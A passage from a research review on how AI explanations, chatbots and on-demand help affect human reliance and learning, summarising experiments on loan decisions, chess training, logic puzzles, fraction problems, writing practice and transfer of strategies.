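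One group saw only the verdicts. Another could look through five kinds of explanation on a dashboard. Two groups reached the same explanations through a chat with fixed options, which in one case steered them towards the facts they had relied on themselves. The last group could type any question to a chatbot powered by GPT-4. In the table, the two columns on the right cover only cases in which a person's first decision differed from the AI's:

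| How the AI explained itself | Average time | Correct final decisions | Switched when the AI was right | Held firm when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 min | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with fixed options | 52 min | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat steered to the person's own reasons | 45 min | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 62 min | 63% | 48% | 11% |

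All the groups with explanations were significantly worse at keeping their correct answers when the AI was wrong. They gained some correct decisions by switching to good advice but lost others by switching to bad advice, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot spent almost three times as long as people without explanations and did about equally well. Every group would have scored higher by always accepting the AI's verdicts.

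The chats didn't clearly improve understanding either. The analysis found no significant advantage over the dashboard, although the chats did improve understanding according to the paper's abstract. When people listed the three facts that mattered most to their decisions, the GPT-4 group's lists matched the AI's ranking less well than the lists from the other groups that received explanations.

He et al. suspect that exploring the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, which made them trust the AI too readily. The experiment didn't test this directly. People might also have relied on the AI too much because they were tired, or because questioning several charts seemed harder than accepting them. The comparison with GPT-4 is a little weaker than the others because the researchers added that group as a follow-up to their original plan.

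### Length, certainty and the cost of checking

Part of the problem may be that people take length as a sign of quality. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, which involved 301 people and varied how language models explained their answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. This is a particular worry for tutoring text written by models, which tends to be long.

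In an experiment by Li and colleagues that Koch describes, people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was no longer involved. Telling people immediately whether they were right reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A tutor that states every rule with complete certainty might therefore leave students more confident than their results justify.

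People can also trust a machine too little. Koch also cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to ignore good advice. Lowering trust across the board would therefore lead people to reject more good advice. Researchers use the term *appropriate reliance* for accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Ratings of trust don't measure this. A student who trusts a tutor completely will do well as long as the tutor is right, without judging any of its advice.

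Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions. The methods researchers tested, including explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance on an AI when they make its advice easier to check. On this account, people may accept bad advice because they have reasonably decided that checking it would take more effort than it's worth. The explanations studied by He and colleagues don't seem to have made checking easy, since people took between 12 and 40 minutes longer with them than without. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that the ingredient lists in their meal study didn't make checking easy either.

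Another answer is that explanations succeed when they show people how the AI's reasoning differs from their own. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which such explanations helped people judge their own abilities and decide what to leave to the AI. Koch and colleagues tried something similar by steering the chat towards people's own reasons, but this made no significant difference to reliance. Pointing to the same facts may not be enough if people still can't tell whether their own interpretation or the AI's is right.

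It also helps to separate an explanation from the evidence for it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does this in a fact-checking study of the roles of evidence and explanations in helping people validate a model's verdict. In the circuit task, "this test splits the suspects most evenly" is an explanation, and a learner can only believe it or not. If the tutor also coloured the two groups of gates, she could check this by counting them. In the five-gate circuit, the best test would show three gates in one colour and two in the other, while a faulty tutor might recommend a test that shows one and four.

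### Learning from a tutor that makes mistakes

A tutor's mistake can affect more decisions than an adviser's, because the student may learn a wrong rule and use it again. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise study, people learned even though the AI sometimes gave bad advice, which they often followed. But the AI made the same number of errors for every group it helped, so the study can't show how much more people would have learned from a tutor that made none.

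Those errors were also scattered over different cases. A consistent error would probably do more damage, because each new example would seem to confirm it. Someone who practised the path-counting rule only on circuits without branches would become more confident in it each time. Researchers could measure how much this matters by comparing a group whose tutor makes scattered errors with a group whose tutor is wrong just as often but always in the same way.

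A tutor might also teach from common mistakes. Xuan and colleagues based their chatbot partly on research into refutation texts, which state a common wrong idea, explain why it is wrong and give the right one. These texts can change people's minds more effectively than correct information alone. For the circuit strategy, a tutor could present the path-counting rule, show that it leads to the one-to-four split in the five-gate circuit, and then explain how to count the suspects correctly. The tutor would have to make clear which rule it endorsed, since someone who skimmed the lesson might remember the wrong one.

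### Formats tested on machine-generated strategies

All these comparisons of animation, text and chat used lessons that people devised or decisions that an AI made. Researchers who have taught machine-generated strategies have usually combined formats or changed the content along with the format. The Island Game and merge sort explanations combined text with pictures, and the two kinds of text in the circuit trial differed in clarity as well as length.

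Matarese and colleagues' power plant study came closest to testing conversation, since people could ask an assistant for its reasons. But nobody was given the same reasons in writing for comparison.

Some of the findings borrowed from other research should apply to machine-generated strategies better than others. Animation strains memory because its images disappear, whether a person or a machine invented the moves, and in any subject, learners can't ask about a mistake they haven't noticed. The results on loan decisions are a less certain guide, because those participants had the AI available for every decision and had no reason to learn to decide without it.

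ALLURE would be a good place for a direct test because it already has animations and chat. Researchers could teach everyone the same rule and four turns, showing the turns to half the students as an animation and to the other half as a row of still images. Within each half, some students would ask a chatbot for the reasons, and each of the others would read the transcript of one of those chats. Everyone would then work without ALLURE on new cubes, including some that the four turns don't suit.

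Such a study would need about 300 students with each kind of picture to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting animation's advantage, if the true advantage is 0.23 standard deviations, the average Berney and Bétrancourt found. The same 600 students could also be used to compare chat with text.

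## What learners can do once the tutor is gone

Nearly all the tests described so far took place within minutes of the teaching. A student who makes the white cross alone at the end of a lesson may have forgotten how a month later. She may also never have learned to handle the hard cases, because she had help with each of them. To check for these problems, researchers have to test students without help, ideally after a delay. Most researchers who have done this studied on-demand help.

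### Twelve weeks with a help button

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited more than 200 chess club students for a 12-week course on a training platform, where the students played against a program set to their own level. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the platform alerted every student when a position held an important opportunity, without giving away the move. If the student then missed the best move, the platform revealed it and explained why it mattered. The researchers also gave some students, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move before they moved.

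Students without the button improved by 64 per cent over the course, and students with it by 30 per cent. The button helped during training games, but according to INSEAD Knowledge, the students without it eventually caught up in those games too. The difference in unaided play remained when the researchers tested everyone again some weeks after the course, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so the shock of losing the button can't fully explain it.

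In the first week, students with the button pressed it about five times a game. By the last week, they pressed it 11 times a game, or once every three to four moves. One of them told the researchers that the button wouldn't win games against people later on.

The researchers point to reduced practice as well as the loss of productive struggle. Students with the button played 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said pressing it made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24 per cent fewer would reduce a 64 per cent gain to about 49 per cent. Fewer games could therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

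There is weaker evidence that the damage came from students asking for help on problems they could have solved themselves. The researchers randomly assigned the button, but students chose when to press it. Those who asked for a move they could have found may have been tired, bored or short of confidence, any of which could slow their progress. Students who had already been spending more hours a week on chess lost less by having the button, but stronger players did not.

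The button showed students the move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation before they had tried. Adding a reason to an answer therefore doesn't make the answer harmless. But this result doesn't count against explanations in general, because both groups could read explanations after a missed move. Nobody trained without alerts and explanations, so the experiment can't show how much these contributed to the 64 per cent gain.

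A third group could have had a button that showed only the idea behind the move, such as "Black's king has no way out of the corner". These students would still have had to find the move, much as Gajos and Mamykina's participants had to choose a meal when they saw only the reason.

### Reviewing the game afterwards

A player who asks for help only after a game has already struggled through it. On Lichess, a free chess website, anyone can have a program rate each move of a finished game and show better ones. The program doesn't explain its reasons in words. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) examined about 403,000 games that 52,000 people had played against chess programs, mostly for practice.

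Players asked for this analysis after 21 per cent of their wins but only 11 per cent of their losses, although a lost game usually contains more mistakes to learn from. Stronger players were more willing to look at their losses.

Each analysed loss was associated with a 0.05-point rise in the accuracy of a player's later moves, on a scale of 0 to 100, and each analysed win with a fall of the same size. Both associations disappeared when Riedl and Bogert controlled for players' motivation. They conclude that motivated players would have improved just as much without the analysis.

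That conclusion depends on how well they separated the effect of the analysis from the effect of being motivated to use it. They relied partly on whether a player had ever used the feature, which should affect learning only by making analysis possible. Keen players probably discover the feature sooner, though, so prior use may also reflect motivation. But even the uncorrected benefit is small, since a player would need to analyse 20 losses to gain one point.

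Players may still have absorbed some of the program's preferences. Those who had analysed more games were more likely to repeat an opening they had used recently. Like the Go professionals, they may have changed their openings more than they improved the rest of their play.

### Paying for answers in a logic puzzle

Two experiments at the University of California, Irvine, gave people answers without explanations. Participants used a set of clues to put six objects in order. Some objects also carried marks that hinted at their place, which people could learn to use during the task. For example, objects with a horizontal line often went fourth. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with optional help from a simulated AI that was always right, then alone again. The researchers measured skill as the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute.

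Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of help. Each solved puzzle earned a point, and each request cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points and revealed the position of one object chosen at random. The last column shows how much people improved between the two periods of working alone:

| Help available | People | Average requests | Improvement (correct objects a minute) |
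|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | – | 1.95 |
| Costly | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 |

People improved less when help was cheaper, which fits the argument against making help readily available, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and none reaches p < 0.10 only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in just one direction. The published figures imply p ≈ 0.2 in the usual two-sided test. All three groups were about equally accurate at the end. People who'd had cheap help took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for those who'd had none. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, which would make any effect of asking harder to detect.

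Wu and colleagues also measured how much people thought for themselves. Their "solo share" is the fraction of the time on a puzzle that passes before the first request. Someone who spends 120 seconds on a puzzle and asks for help after 90 has a solo share of 0.75, and someone who never asks has a solo share of 1. The researchers averaged this over all of a person's puzzles and used it in a statistical model:

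**expected gain in skill = a + b × initial skill + c × solo share**

The estimate for c was positive, with a 95 per cent credible interval that only just excluded zero (0.002 to 0.246). One extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute period was associated with about 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster solving later. The number of requests, which the researchers tested in place of solo share, didn't predict improvement.

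This could mean that how long people think before asking matters more than how often they ask. But Wu and colleagues didn't assign people to think for longer, and those who chose to may have been more interested in the puzzles. The measure is also crude, because it counts all the time before a request as independent work, even if the person is distracted, and excludes any time spent afterwards reasoning about what the revealed position implies.

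*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment with 132 people that kept the price of a request the same and varied how much it revealed. People could make one request per puzzle, which gave them the positions of either one object or three. Six objects can stand in 720 orders, so before anyone reads the clues, knowing one position leaves 120 possible orders and knowing three leaves six.

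The smaller answer seemed to do more harm than the fuller one, even though it left people more to work out. People who could get one position from the AI did worse afterwards than people without AI (p = 0.08), while those who could get three did about as well on average as people without AI. Wu and colleagues suggest that weak help interrupts people's thinking without making the puzzle much easier. Sometimes the smaller answer only repeated one of the clues.

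The average for the fuller help obscures a difference between stronger and weaker solvers. Among people who could get three positions, those who had started above the median later placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute, compared with 4.82 without AI. Those who had started below the median placed 2.63, compared with 3.36 without AI. The weaker solvers asked for help more often and earlier.

Weaker solvers also seem to have overestimated how much they had learned. With the fuller help, they agreed more strongly than stronger solvers that they had "found a strategy", with average ratings of 4.37 and 4.04. Without AI, the two halves gave almost the same ratings (4.13 and 4.06). This evidence is limited to a small difference in one survey question, among 43 people.

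Revealing a position gives the solver an answer, such as that an object goes fourth in this puzzle, which doesn't help with the next one. An explanation might include something people could reuse, such as that a horizontal line usually means fourth place, or that it's best to start with a clue that fixes an object's position outright. The Irvine experiments therefore can't show that explanations on demand hold learners back.

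They do suggest that people stop thinking sooner when help is available, a drawback that explanations might share. A good explanation could make up for this by helping people with later puzzles. To test this, researchers could keep the same button and price, but have the button reveal a position to some people and a general hint to others.

### People who wanted hints and people who wanted answers

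The closest existing comparison is the second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). In it, 585 people solved three easy fraction problems alone, practised on 11 more, and then solved a final three alone. During practice, 308 of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers removed it without warning before the final three problems. Pay didn't depend on the score.

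People who'd had the assistant solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent of the control group (p = 0.020). Liu and colleagues also asked them how they had mainly used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% |
| No assistant available (control group) | 277 | 77% |

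The people who asked for answers also skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, compared with 5 per cent for those who asked for hints. All these groups had done about equally well on the first three problems, which suggests that answers are harmful and hints are not, but doesn't prove it.

The third row of the table is a reason to be careful. People who ignored the assistant had the same practice as the control group but solved 12 percentage points more. The assistant can't have taught them anything, so the difference must come mostly from who chose not to use it. That difference is as large as the one between the answer-seekers and the control group.

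A rough calculation gives a fairer comparison. Because the researchers assigned the assistant at random, about 12 per cent of the control group would presumably have ignored it too, and would have solved 89 per cent of the final problems. The rest of the control group must then have averaged about 75 per cent. People who did use the assistant averaged 68 per cent, so using it lowered their average by about seven points. We can't tell how much of this loss came from hints and how much from answers without knowing how the hint-seekers would have done alone. If they were unusually conscientious, they might have reached 80 per cent, and the hints would have lowered their scores.

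Eason Chen's *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* found a similar pattern among 148 students in a university discrete mathematics course. They could use both a chatbot and a tool that commented on proofs they had already written. Students who used the chatbot more had lower exam scores, even after adjusting for earlier performance, but those who used the proof tool more did not. Students who mainly asked the chatbot for solutions scored about half a standard deviation lower. The study has the same weakness, since struggling students may have turned to the chatbot more, as Chen acknowledges.

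### When easy help led to better work

Two large experiments found the opposite. In one, from *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), 2,238 people read a short lesson on five principles of clear writing, such as using fewer words. Some then practised by rewriting a badly written cover letter alone, some practised with an AI tool that immediately rewrote it for them, and the rest didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI.

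People who had practised with the tool spent less time and typed about a quarter as much as people who had practised alone, but their final letters were 0.38 standard deviations better. The difference was just as large a day later. The language model that graded the letters might have favoured writing in its own style, but human judges also chose the AI group's letters slightly more often when asked whom they would interview.

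In a later experiment with 2,003 people, some only looked at a letter that the AI tool had rewritten. They learned as much as those who used the tool and took much less time. Neither group thought they had learned more than people who practised alone, so the AI didn't give them false confidence.

Everyone had read the principles first, and the rewritten letter was a worked example of them. The experiment therefore shows what an example adds to an explanation, not whether it can replace one. The example was also compared with a weak alternative. Struggling alone isn't productive if learners can't tell what a good result looks like, and a few minutes of practice alone did almost nothing. A day later, people who had practised alone wrote no better than people who hadn't practised.

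Anyone can also see what has improved in a finished letter, such as shorter sentences and a main point that now comes first. Lira and colleagues doubt that the same would hold in mathematics or programming, where the final answer often doesn't reveal how to reach it. Chess moves and circuit tests are more like mathematics in this respect.

Hamsa Bastani has suggested making students wait before they get help, or limiting how often they can ask. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested a delay in the other experiment, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*. They gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading alone. All the students then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the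 text or the tutor.

Students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text (p < 0.01). Those who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 higher than the text-only group, which could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that the delay would help, but students who waited scored 0.21 lower than those who had the tutor from the start (p = 0.066), though it's not certain that waiting did harm.

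Students with immediate access to the chat still read the book for nearly six minutes before asking anything, and they asked more as time went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the chat opened. Fischer and colleagues think these students had accumulated points of confusion that the others had cleared up as they read. Both tutored groups became more confident of their scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, although only the group with immediate access had clearly learned more.

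This is better evidence about explanations on demand than the chess course provides, because the students had no exercises that the tutor could do for them. A student who asks what a term means can go back to the page and follow the argument. The chess button revealed the best move, so students who used it skipped what they had come to practise. By the same reasoning, a circuit tutor could probably explain at any time which gates count as "before" a test point, because the learner would still have to choose the test.

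However, 25 minutes is too short for a bad habit to develop. The chess students also held back at first, and took 12 weeks to double their requests. The economics students took their test straight away, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. Students who said they seldom put off important work seemed to benefit most from the tutor. This fits the finding that keener chess players lost less, though Fischer and colleagues warn that this part of their analysis is only suggestive.

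### Carrying a strategy to a different task

In all these experiments, the final test used the same kind of task as the practice. A new kind of task is harder, and in the circuit trial, neither sort of explanation helped people apply the halving strategy to pipes or lists. One remedy is to explain how the new task differs from the old one. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, tried this with pairs of AI systems, such as two that use the same facts about a patient, one to estimate the risk of diabetes and the other to estimate the risk of heart disease.

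Each explanation was a list of weights, which say how much each fact raises or lowers the estimate. To explain the second system, the researchers showed how to get its weights from those of the first:

**new weight = scale × old weight**

Body mass index had a similar weight in the diabetes and heart disease scores. Age counted 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes. Average blood sugar had about a fifth as much weight in the heart disease score as in the diabetes score, and it moved the score in the opposite direction.

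In the first experiment, 400 people learned about one system and then estimated the results of both, first with the weights hidden and then with their group's explanation. For the second system, some had no explanation, some saw only the first system's weights, some saw the second system's own weights, and some saw the scales that linked the two. People who saw the scales made the most accurate estimates for the second system and were best at judging how much the weights changed between the two systems.

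The method worked less well when the two systems used different facts, such as height and weight instead of body mass index. The link between them was then a grid of numbers, which some students in a preliminary study found overwhelming. In the main experiment on these grids, with 222 people, the grid was no better than a separate list of weights for estimating health risks.

Wang and colleagues tested whether people could reproduce an AI's estimates, not whether they could make good medical judgements. But the formula is so simple that reproducing an estimate means applying the machine's rule. In the preliminary study, people who had no explanation of the second system, and so no link to the first, tended to reuse the first one's weights. The player in the counters game who kept leaving multiples of four made the same mistake, and a tutor could have prevented it by stating the more general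 rule. This approach works only if the tutor's designer can foresee how the task will change.

Another remedy is to have learners explain the solutions themselves. In Chen's calculus experiment, 92 people practised for an hour. One group only solved problems, a second also chose explanations of their solutions from a menu, and a third wrote explanations in their own words. A language model graded each written explanation red, yellow or green, and supplied a correct one after two consecutive poor attempts.

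People who wrote explanations got through about 17 problems, compared with 59 for those who only solved them, yet both groups improved by about nine percentage points overall. On the transfer test, which asked whether a problem gave enough information to be solved, people who wrote explanations scored 11.9 points higher than those who only solved problems (p = 0.030). Choosing explanations from a menu made no significant difference, which fits Chi's view that producing something teaches more than selecting it.

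The test favoured the writers by giving credit for written reasons, which they had spent an hour practising. On the multiple-choice part alone, their nine-point advantage could easily be due to chance (p = 0.183). The experiment also can't separate the effect of writing from that of the grades and corrections. All the groups had the same hour, so extra study time can't explain the result, though it might in the experiments where people with explanations took longer. A tutor for the counters game could use this method by asking why taking two from a pile of ten wins, and stating the rule only after two poor answers.
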